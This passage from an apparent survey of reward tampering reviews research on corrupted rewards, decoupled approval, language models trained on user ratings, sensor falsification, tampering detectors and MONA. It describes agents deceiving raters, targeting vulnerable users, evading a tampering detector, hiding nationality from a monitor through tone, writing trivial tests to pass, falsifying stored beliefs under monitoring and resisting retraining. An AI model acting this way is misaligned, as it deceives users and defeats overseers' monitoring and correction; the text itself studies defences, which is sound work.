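All of these designs need data from which an agent could in principle work out the intended reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when such data exist. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which is turned into the observed reward by a corruption function that can vary between states. For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The model doesn't distinguish tampering from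 a badly chosen reward, so it also covers a boat-racing program that lost every race because it kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets.

Their first theorem shows that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the true reward the best policy would have earned and the true reward the agent earns. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could suffer.

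The proof pairs every possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed, so a state with true reward 0.8 in one world has true reward 0.2 in the other. The corruption also differs, so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so if it earns 80 over a hundred steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations are also consistent with the shower's reward being genuine and the reward for cakes being corrupt.

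Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that some states are known to be safe, that only a few of the others are corrupt, and that states with high true reward are common. Even so, an agent that tries to maximise true reward, and treats observed reward only as evidence of it, can do badly. In some problems of this kind, its long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Its only evidence about the shower's reward is the reading it gets in the shower, so it has nothing to check that reading against.

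Decoupled feedback removes this limitation by giving the agent information about states other than the one it is in. A person in the kitchen can report that standing in the shower is worthless, and that report doesn't pass through the sensor that the shower damages. Everitt and colleagues note that several existing methods provide such feedback, including learning from an expert's actions, from stories, and from a person's occasional careful evaluations.

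The smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, each state provides a report on both states. If both reports give 0 and 1, the agent knows they are right, because they could only be wrong if both states were corrupt.

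When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough, because at most one is false and the majority is right. An agent that can travel between all the states will collect the reports it needs in finite time, and its long-run regret per step falls to zero.

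The result depends on the assumption that corruption comes from the agent's current location, as with a faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that an irrational or mistaken person probably needs a different analysis. The assumption fits especially badly when an assistant has lastingly changed its user's preferences, because the user takes the new preferences into every later situation, and any number of reports may then agree on the wrong answer. Everitt and Hutter add that a long enough stream of corrupted data might train a reward model to stop penalising corruption that it had at first penalised. Slowing the model's learning would delay this, but it would also delay the owner's legitimate corrections.

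### REALab and decoupled approval

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested decoupled feedback in REALab, a simulated world they built so that all feedback passes through objects the agent can push. A register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes a number. The feedback program writes a number by moving one block, and the agent learns from whatever distance it then reads. The agent corrupts one reading if it pushes that block, and every later reading as well if it pushes the other, which serves as the reference point. The researchers compare the agent to a personal assistant, where the blocks stand for the user and pushing them stands for changing the user's preferences or answers.

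Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a learning method that combines approval with decoupling. Approval is the supervisor's judgment of how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected approval without planning further ahead. Decoupling means that the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from that answer.

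To see why this helps, suppose the agent can collect an apple, which the supervisor scores at 1, or push a block, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to any feedback that arrives at that step. An ordinary agent receives 1 for the apple and 10 for the push, so it learns to push. A decoupled agent carries out the push with some probability p, whichever action it asks about. The average feedback is therefore

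about the apple: 1 + 10p

about the push: 0 + 10p

The apple always scores 1 higher. Tampering inflates both scores equally, so it doesn't reinforce itself. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average learning step is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback, as long as tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about.

In the main experiment, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

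| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning version | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning version | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy-gradient version | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy-gradient version | 6% | 13.7 |
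| Ordinary, with secure rewards the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent moves the blocks by accident, since an agent with secure rewards gains nothing by moving them. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to seek out a register, but it still tampered when it came across one on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

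Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, penalised the agent according to the network's estimate, and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50%. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to turn between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

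The experiment made the supervisor's job unrealistically easy. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge. A human supervisor would also have to assess actions that the agent never carried out. The assumption about tampering is also strong, and Uesato and colleagues say it fails for "self-aggrandising" actions, which specifically raise the feedback given about those same actions, such as an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good for them. They suspect that the method can tolerate some of these actions if the agent rarely tries them, but they did not prove it.

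### Language models that learn from ratings

A chatbot's output goes straight to the person who rates it, so each reply can both do the task and influence the score. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training language models on ratings from end users, such as a thumbs up, as well as from paid annotators. They used reinforcement learning with simulated users in settings based on practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings.

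These behaviours can act on different parts of the chain. If a model falsely tells a user that it has completed a booking, it changes what the user believes, and the user may then give a sincere rating based on that false belief. If it encourages a user to depend on it, it changes the person who gives the ratings. Neither behaviour requires access to a file or a reward register, and a developer who inspected the scoring software would find it intact.

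Williams and Carroll also varied the proportion of users who were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model's average behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it treats vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model manipulates all of them and nobody else, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no manipulation. Testing with paid annotators could also miss it if none of them resembles the vulnerable users.

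Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often training on real ratings would have this effect. It does show that a model can influence people without a long-term plan. Training reinforces whatever replies received high ratings, including those that received them through manipulation. The accidental loop that Everitt and Hutter described works the same way. Decoupled approval would be hard to apply here, since users normally rate the reply they have just read. Even a reply shown only for evaluation can persuade the person evaluating it.

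Developers can replace the human rater with another language model, but the new grader then occupies the same place in the causal chain. An answer might sway it with a confident tone, a false statement that the work has passed its tests, or text addressed to the grader. If the grader's weights stay fixed, this is closer to input tampering than to feedback tampering, because the answer changes how the work appears to an intact reward function. If the grades later train a reward model, the effect can outlast the answer. Current-utility evaluation protects the grader's weights in either case, but the grader still takes the answer as input and can be swayed by it. Africa and Ting's self-grading models were the extreme case, because the same model wrote both the answer and the grade.

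Williams and Carroll discuss two remedies that look promising at first: continued safety training and language-model judges that filter out problematic replies during training. Such a judge has the same weakness as REALab's tampering detector. If it catches obvious manipulation but misses subtler forms, the subtly manipulative replies stay in the training data with their high ratings, and further training makes them more common.

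## Sensors and other inputs to the reward function

An intact reward function can still be misled by false camera images, test results or logs, just as a language-model judge can be swayed by a persuasive answer. Some agents have falsified the logs of their own commands. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a change in the relationship between what the reward function observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. A change counts as tampering only if it goes beyond the variation the designer intended. A cleaning robot changes its camera image whenever it turns its head, but this isn't tampering because the designer expected it. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and Hutter, a factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function classify an unfinished job as done.

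### Why current-utility evaluation doesn't help

Everitt and colleagues write the reading at time t as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Sₜ stands for the task-relevant features of the world, such as the dirt on the floor. Θᴼₜ stands for whatever determines how those features appear in the reading. A picture held in front of the lens is a change to Θᴼₜ. The camera still works and still shows what is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on the floor. This gives the agent a path to reward:

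A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Under current-utility evaluation, an agent can't raise its score by changing the reward function, but it can still do so by changing the function's input. For example, a false image of a clean floor gets the top score.

The observation function is harder to freeze than the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function takes a string of bits, so an agent can run it on any image it imagines, while the observation function takes a state of the world, which nobody can feed into a program. To score O(Sₜ; Θᴼₖ), the image that today's unobstructed camera would give of a future floor, the agent would need its own estimate of the floor, separate from the images. Belief-based reward uses such an estimate.

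### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model complete control over the inputs with an imaginary device, the delusion box. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the real world, and a box between it and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉₜ, and the agent receives

oₜ = d(aₜ, oᵉₜ)

Each action aₜ combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run on the incoming observation. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box.

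| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, as early as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a predictable series |
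| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement learner has to be fairly confident that the box exists before it gives up ordinary rewards. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Per step, its two options are then worth

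using the box: at least P

not using it: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P)

The second line generously assumes that the agent would receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. Using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure there is a box; at 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeker needs much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If two false observations would satisfy the goal and the real work takes ten steps, it uses the box by the time P exceeds 2²⁻¹⁰, about 0.4%. Its utility function never changes, so it has the protection of current-utility evaluation, but it still falsifies its inputs because the function refers only to observations.

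The knowledge-seeker wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It wrote the box's program itself, so it can learn little from the output beyond the fact that the box exists. The inner environment is more complex, and true observations of it rule out more hypotheses. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for a generally intelligent system. But it avoids the box only because false data are useless for its goal. This doesn't help a designer who wants a clean floor, because a knowledge-seeker would study the dirt and have no reason to remove it.

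The reinforcement learner can use the delusion box to overwrite its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, but the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Being blind matters if something in the world can destroy the agent's program. In a simplified version of this case, Ring and Orseau show that an optimal reinforcement learner with the box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact, because it already has all the reward it can get and needs only to go on existing. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

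### One sensor or two

Blindness is a cost of tampering whenever the agent and the reward function use the same sensor. A robot that steers by the camera its reward function reads can't cover the lens and still see where it is going. In the diagram, the observation then has a second kind of path to reward:

Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁

An agent that relies on the same observation as its reward function has a reason to keep that observation informative, which weakens its incentive to falsify it. If the reward function has its own ceiling camera, a robot can cover that camera without losing its own view. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate sensors strengthen the net incentive to tamper. Many practical systems have this separation. A coding agent reads files and program output directly, while its reward may depend on a few test results that it doesn't need for anything else.

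A shared sensor may still not be enough to prevent tampering. A reward maximiser values sight only while it helps to earn more reward, so an agent that has secured the maximum reward for every later step may no longer need to see. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker blind themselves for this reason.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. It contains one diamond, and the agent sees only four tiles, above and to its right. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Whenever the agent visits a special tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four visible positions, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The fake diamonds stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

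An honest agent can push the real diamond into the goal area and receive a reward of 1 per step. A tampering agent visits the special tile four times and then goes to the goal area. If all four visible tiles lie inside that area, it receives 4 per step without delivering a real diamond. An agent that uses current-utility evaluation does the same. It can no longer see the real contents of any tile, but it only has to remember the way to the goal area.

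### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The reward function in this gridworld depends only on the latest image. A history-based reward function also receives every earlier action and observation, so it has a record of the visits to the special tile. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function can, in principle, always remove the problem. Suppose some deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same history with the same action, reliably does the task. The reward function can check the full history to see whether the agent has followed that policy so far, and give reward only until the first deviation. In the gridworld, it would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops, which pushes the diamond into the goal area.

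Assuming that such a policy exists is a weak assumption, but it does require the observations to contain some information about the task if the environment is unfamiliar or unpredictable, because the right action then depends on what has happened. For example, no policy can reliably clean a floor if neither its camera nor any other input ever registers dirt.

The result is nearly useless in practice. To write this reward function, the designer has to know the right action in every situation, and could then program the agent directly, without reinforcement learning. Designers use rewards because recognising a finished task is easier than specifying how to do it. A less restrictive function could allow any route to the goal and ignore diamonds that appear after the agent visits the special tile, but the designer would have to know about that tile and every other way to falsify the image.

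History-based rewards also do not protect the reward function itself from tampering, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with current-utility evaluation or another design that does.

### Keeping plans to the original channels

If an agent shares a camera with its reward function and feeds that camera false images, it can no longer use the camera to see the world. Everitt and Hutter consider a way around this. The agent could create a second set of sensors and motors, use these to act in the world, and feed its original camera images of a perfect result. The reward function would keep giving the maximum reward, and the agent could do as it liked.

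They propose to exclude such plans through action-observation grounding, which restricts the agent to policies that take the actions and observations on its original channels as input and produce an action on its original channel. A search over these policies never evaluates a plan in which the agent receives information or acts through another channel. The agent tries to improve the future readings of its original sensors through its original actions.

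The idealised agents in Everitt and Hutter's report satisfy this requirement by definition, because the mathematics includes no other policies. It is an open question whether practical systems do. Everitt and Hutter cite a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, in which an optimisation process designing a radio controller found a solution outside the space its designers had in mind.

Even perfect grounding solves only part of the problem, because an agent can still manipulate its observations through its original channels. For example, a cleaning robot can use its original arm to hold a picture in front of its original camera. Everitt and Hutter think observations are harder to protect than the reward signal or the reward function because observations come earlier in the causal chain, in a part the agent doesn't observe.

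### Detecting false measurements

If the incentive remains, an overseer can look for signs of tampering and withhold reward when it finds them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing whether a language model's internal information could reveal tampering. Each example describes a situation in text and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. The measurements are always right on a small trusted set, but on a larger untrusted set they may all be positive even though the outcome didn't occur. The detector gets no correct labels for these cases.

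The simplest collection consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. The program then prints the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, along with a text description of the contents. In one tampered example, other code first changes the vault so that it always reports the right shine and a description that includes a diamond. The robber then swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

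| Collection | What the detector has to judge | Share of untrusted training examples with all-positive measurements that were false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | 20% | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really earned its target profit or deceived the auditor | 45% | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
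| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | 9% | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | 11% | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They hoped the model would have to keep track of the real outcome to do this well. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate real successes from false ones. The score was the probability that a probe would rate a random real success above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the stories, some of the simpler methods scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate false successes above real ones.

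The technique that did best on the stories uses disagreement among the measurements. If the vault's hardness is right but its description lacks the word "diamond", someone has probably tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then checked whether it also picked out cases of completely successful tampering. Their techniques failed on the text and function collections, which contain no strong evidence from failed tampering attempts and were also the hardest for the model to predict. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reason for this failure would also apply in practice.

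The researchers wrote the examples themselves or generated them with other models, and none came from an agent trained to avoid detection. This gap is serious because the agent that trained against a tampering detector in REALab learned to evade it.

Two papers from 2026 develop related ideas, though neither is about agents that tamper with their rewards. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* distinguishes false readings from real changes by their downstream effects. For instance, a cleaning robot's dust container gets heavier if the robot picks up dirt, but not if it only falsifies the camera image. However, the paper's model assumes that anomalies occur independently. This is reasonable for sensors that break by chance, but an agent that wants the floor to look clean has a reason to falsify the camera image and the weight reading together.

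*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines the model instead of its measurements. The defender has a trained model and trusted examples on which it behaves normally. Influence functions estimate how strongly two examples depend on the same parts of the model, so the defender can use them to check whether a new output has the same kind of cause as the trusted ones. In the vault, the detector would test whether the model predicts positive measurements for the usual reason, that the diamond is there. Like Roger and colleagues' method, it needs a trusted set that contains no tampering.

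### Blocking the camera

Many ways of falsifying a sensor require the agent to spend some steps interfering before it collects the extra reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to remove the incentive for this preparation, so that the overseer doesn't have to detect the tampering.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to maximise only the reward for the current step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still do long tasks, but its foresight has to come from the overseer. If covering a camera would lead to extra reward ten steps later, the training gives the agent no credit for that reward, and the overseer has no reason to approve of covering the camera.

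Farquhar and colleagues prove this with the directed-path rule. In MONA's diagram, paths run from an action through the resulting state to that step's reward and approval. Later rewards aren't utilities for that action, so the agent has no incentive to control them or the states that lead to them. It still has an incentive to control the approval score, for instance by misleading a human rater about what the action will achieve.

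Their gridworld, Camera Dropbox, has four by four tiles, two boxes, and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can push the other box into the hole unseen and then push in the first. It receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Doing the task properly earns less than 1, while blocking the camera and delivering both boxes earns at least 1.50. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the tampering agent's intended reward from the boxes is 0.

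The camera here controls when the episode ends but doesn't supply the count of boxes. The test therefore differs slightly from one in which the agent falsifies the reading that determines its reward, although the agent interferes with the sensor in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 (MONA) to all 50. The one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. In a separate test with neural networks, they ran each kind of training ten times. On average, MONA led to the intended behaviour and ordinary training led to tampering. They also started MONA from a policy that always tampered. It unlearned the tampering and learned the proper task in about as many steps as training from scratch took, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering how to tamper.

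The approval scores were unusually good because they came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Random noise was then added to imitate a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without tampering. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, up to three, it could safely plan further ahead. A designer can't calculate a safe horizon from this result without knowing how many steps the shortest way to tamper takes.

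Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests work like a sensor the agent builds for itself. A separate model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less observed reward but did better on independent tests.

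In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that checked for references to nationality found almost none. MONA prevented the model from learning to do this. The monitor probably did not teach the model to hide the information, because the model still used tone when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

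The loan task also shows that an overseer can easily undo the protection. In one version, the approval for a summary depended on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the result. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems useful in advance, not on its actual results. By the same reasoning, an overseer who waited for the camera's later images before approving an action would restore the incentive to block the camera.

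This restriction prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The designer has to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately. Farquhar and colleagues warn that nobody knows how small those steps must be for a system far more capable than people.

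## The agent's own beliefs

If the reward function scores a cleaning robot's estimate of the dirt on the floor instead of its camera image, the robot gains nothing by covering the camera, because doing so gives it no new information about the floor. Hibbard proposed this design, belief-based reward, in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

Suppose the cleaning robot knows that 10 pieces of dirt remain. Its reward at each step is then:

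| What the robot does | Pieces in the camera image | Pieces in the robot's estimate | Observation-based reward | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Picks up all the dirt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Overwrites its estimate with 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The agent can no longer increase its reward by covering the camera, but it can now do so by editing the estimate. Whether this design is better depends on how hard the beliefs are to corrupt compared with the camera, and on whether the reward function can interpret them.

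### From readings to a model of the world

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It starts by choosing the program q₀ that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

q₀ = the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. The agent then considers each sequence of hidden states z that the model might have gone through, and averages their utilities:

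u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

If the robot is 80% sure that there are 10 pieces of dirt on the floor and 20% sure that there are none, its utility is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8.

Using a weighted average removes the robot's incentive to avoid looking for dirt. Suppose a room has a 40% chance of containing 10 pieces of dirt. If the reward function scored only the most likely state, the robot would receive 0 if it stayed out and −4 on average if it looked, so it would have a reason not to look. With the weighted average, it expects −4 either way.

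The history also has to include the agent's actions. A robot that remembers only images can't tell a clean floor from a covered lens, but if it also remembers covering the lens, it can discount the images that follow. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the real world, because he knows it is make-believe.

Hibbard tests the idea on two small examples. In one, three hidden on/off variables normally run through a fixed cycle of seven combinations, but the pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can also replace both readings with values it chooses. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then miss the breaks and guess less accurately.

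In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can be sure of its prediction on three of every four steps and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. With falsified readings, it would average 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents. Hibbard also notes in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that the argument requires a world with some randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model can work out the present state without looking, so it places no extra value on further observations. It would have no reason to cover its camera or to keep the lens clear.

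The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but a model can be good enough for everyday work and still be wrong about a few unusual situations. An agent that searches for high scores will tend to find the situations where the error is in its favour. Opryshko and colleagues' agents did something similar when they learned to exploit errors in a frozen reward model.

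### Editing the belief

A capable robot could edit its stored estimate or the program that updates it. Majha and colleagues consider whether correct reasoning would prevent this, since Bayes' rule determines what an agent should believe after any observation. They say it is unclear whether the rule is enough. Their own example suggests it isn't, because a robot can apply the rule perfectly and then overwrite the memory address that holds the result.

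Everitt and colleagues remove the motive in the same way that current-utility evaluation does for the reward function. The agent scores imagined futures with its present predictive model, the part that forms beliefs and predicts observations. At time k, the two ways of scoring a plan are:

with the beliefs it will have stored: Σ R(Bₜ)

with its present predictive model: Σ R(Bᵏₜ)

Bₜ is whatever the agent's memory will contain at time t. Bᵏₜ is what the predictive model from time k would output about time t, given the events the agent imagines.

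If the robot scores plans by the beliefs it will have stored in memory, overwriting its estimate of the dirt scores higher than cleaning, just as rewriting the reward program did for a reward maximiser. If it instead scores plans with its present model, it predicts that 10 pieces of dirt will still be on the floor after it overwrites its memory, so cleaning scores higher. Editing the update program doesn't help it either, because the current version of that program produces every belief in the sum.

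As with the reward function, the agent will later plan with whatever model it has by then, which can create time-inconsistency. A protective agent takes this into account, and its diagram contains the path

A₁ → predictive model₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃

where today's model still computes B₃. The agent therefore has a possible reason to keep its predictive model as it is. This protects the model from tampering, but it could also lead the agent to resist retraining that would make its predictions better. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent could accept a new model if someone updated the reward function to match. Hibbard's framework avoids the question by keeping model learning out of the agent's plans. An agent can't use its existing model to look ahead and discover that another model is more accurate, so it has to learn the better model by looking back at its record of actions and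 observations.

An indifferent agent plans as if it will keep using its present predictive model. In its planning, no causal path leads from its actions through its future model to a reward, so it has no instrumental goal to change or preserve the model. Everitt and colleagues show this for a fixed reward function and a predictive model that is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The result also requires the agent to assume that its later selves won't treat a future predictive model as evidence about the world.

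An agent's beliefs are no longer private once someone monitors them, and the monitoring can give the agent a reason to falsify them. If the owner reads the robot's stored estimate and switches the robot off whenever the estimate exceeds 20 pieces, the robot can keep cleaning by storing a lower number and keeping the true one elsewhere. Even the robot's present model would predict that this would leave the floor cleaner.

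### Reading the belief

A robot with honest beliefs can still receive the wrong reward if the reward function interprets them incorrectly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues with two possible states of the world, one predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose state 1 is a clean floor, state 2 is a dirty one, and the reward equals the first of the robot's two probabilities. At first, the robot receives 0.9 when it is 90% sure that the floor is clean. If retraining swaps the order of the probabilities, it receives 0.1 for the same belief and 0.9 when it is 90% sure that the floor is dirty. The robot now gets the most reward by spreading dirt, even though the floor and the reward program are unchanged and nobody has tampered with anything.

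Real belief states are much harder to read. Everitt and colleagues note that the internal state of a recurrent neural network can serve as one. Such a state may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into them, even if it never edits its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an agent with no motive to tamper with its predictive model leaves the relationship between the world and its belief states stable, so the states are interpretable in principle.

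Retraining can also remove the concept that the reward refers to. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. According to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an agent that upgrades or replaces its ontology faces an ontological crisis, because its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. It has to resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals. For example, the cleaning robot might learn a better model that tracks dust, pollen and skin flakes by weight and contains no countable pieces of dirt, which would leave a reward of −1 per piece undefined.

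In Hibbard's design, the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function begins as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent then has to find the parts of its learned model that match John Smith and his health. If it finds no match, it either fails or keeps learning in case it finds one later. If it keeps learning after it has found a match, the match may change.

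Demski describes a possible repair in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The designer keeps the original labelled examples and retrains the classifier, the program that recognises the goal, whenever the model changes. This would fix the swapped numbers, since labelled pictures of clean floors would show which number now stands for "clean". It would help less if the new model made distinctions that the examples don't cover, such as whether pollen in the air counts as dirt.

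### What the observations never revealed

A belief state summarises the agent's past actions and observations, so it can't contain information that they lack. If none of a robot's sensors can detect fine dust, no reward function over its beliefs can teach it to remove that dust.

Even when the history contains the information, the model may not keep it. Designers often train a predictive model only to forecast observations, and Everitt and colleagues note that representing progress on a task helps such a model only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Suppose the robot sweeps dirt under the rug in full view of its camera. If nobody ever lifts the rug, the hidden dirt doesn't affect later images, so training doesn't encourage the model to keep counting it. The robot's estimate could then fall to 0 without any edit to its memory.

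The design works in the gridworld where an agent can stick fake diamonds over its view. The agent sees the real diamond before any tampering, and adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes. Real positions can therefore affect later images, so keeping track of them helps a model predict those images. It would help much less if the fakes were permanent.

A designer can reduce the problem by making the reward function give a reward only when the belief state shows clearly that the agent has finished the task. The robot then has a reason to lift the rug and look. But this works only if the robot has some way to find out whether it has finished.

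### A goal that includes the camera

An agent can have an accurate model, readable beliefs and no wish to edit them, and still choose to distort its own sensor readings. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show when this happens. They divide the state of the world into a distortion d and an inner state x. The distortion turns a true reading into the one the agent receives, and the inner state is everything else, such as the dirt on the floor.

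If the utility depends only on the inner state, the expected utility of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(x | a) × u(x)

An action's value no longer depends on the distortion, so two actions with the same effect on the floor have the same value, whatever they do to the camera. The agent therefore has no incentive to deceive itself. Everitt and Hutter call this result "no direct wireheading". The proof takes only a few lines because the distortions don't affect the utility, so summing over them leaves only the inner states.

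Their counterexample is a utility function that does depend on the distortion:

u(x, d) = d(u′(x))

Here u′ is the proper score for the inner state, and the agent's utility is that score after distortion. If the floor has 10 pieces of dirt, u′ is −10, but the utility is 0 if the distortion turns every score into 0. The robot may know that the floor is dirty and the camera covered, but it prefers covering the camera to leaving it alone because its goal is a good reading.

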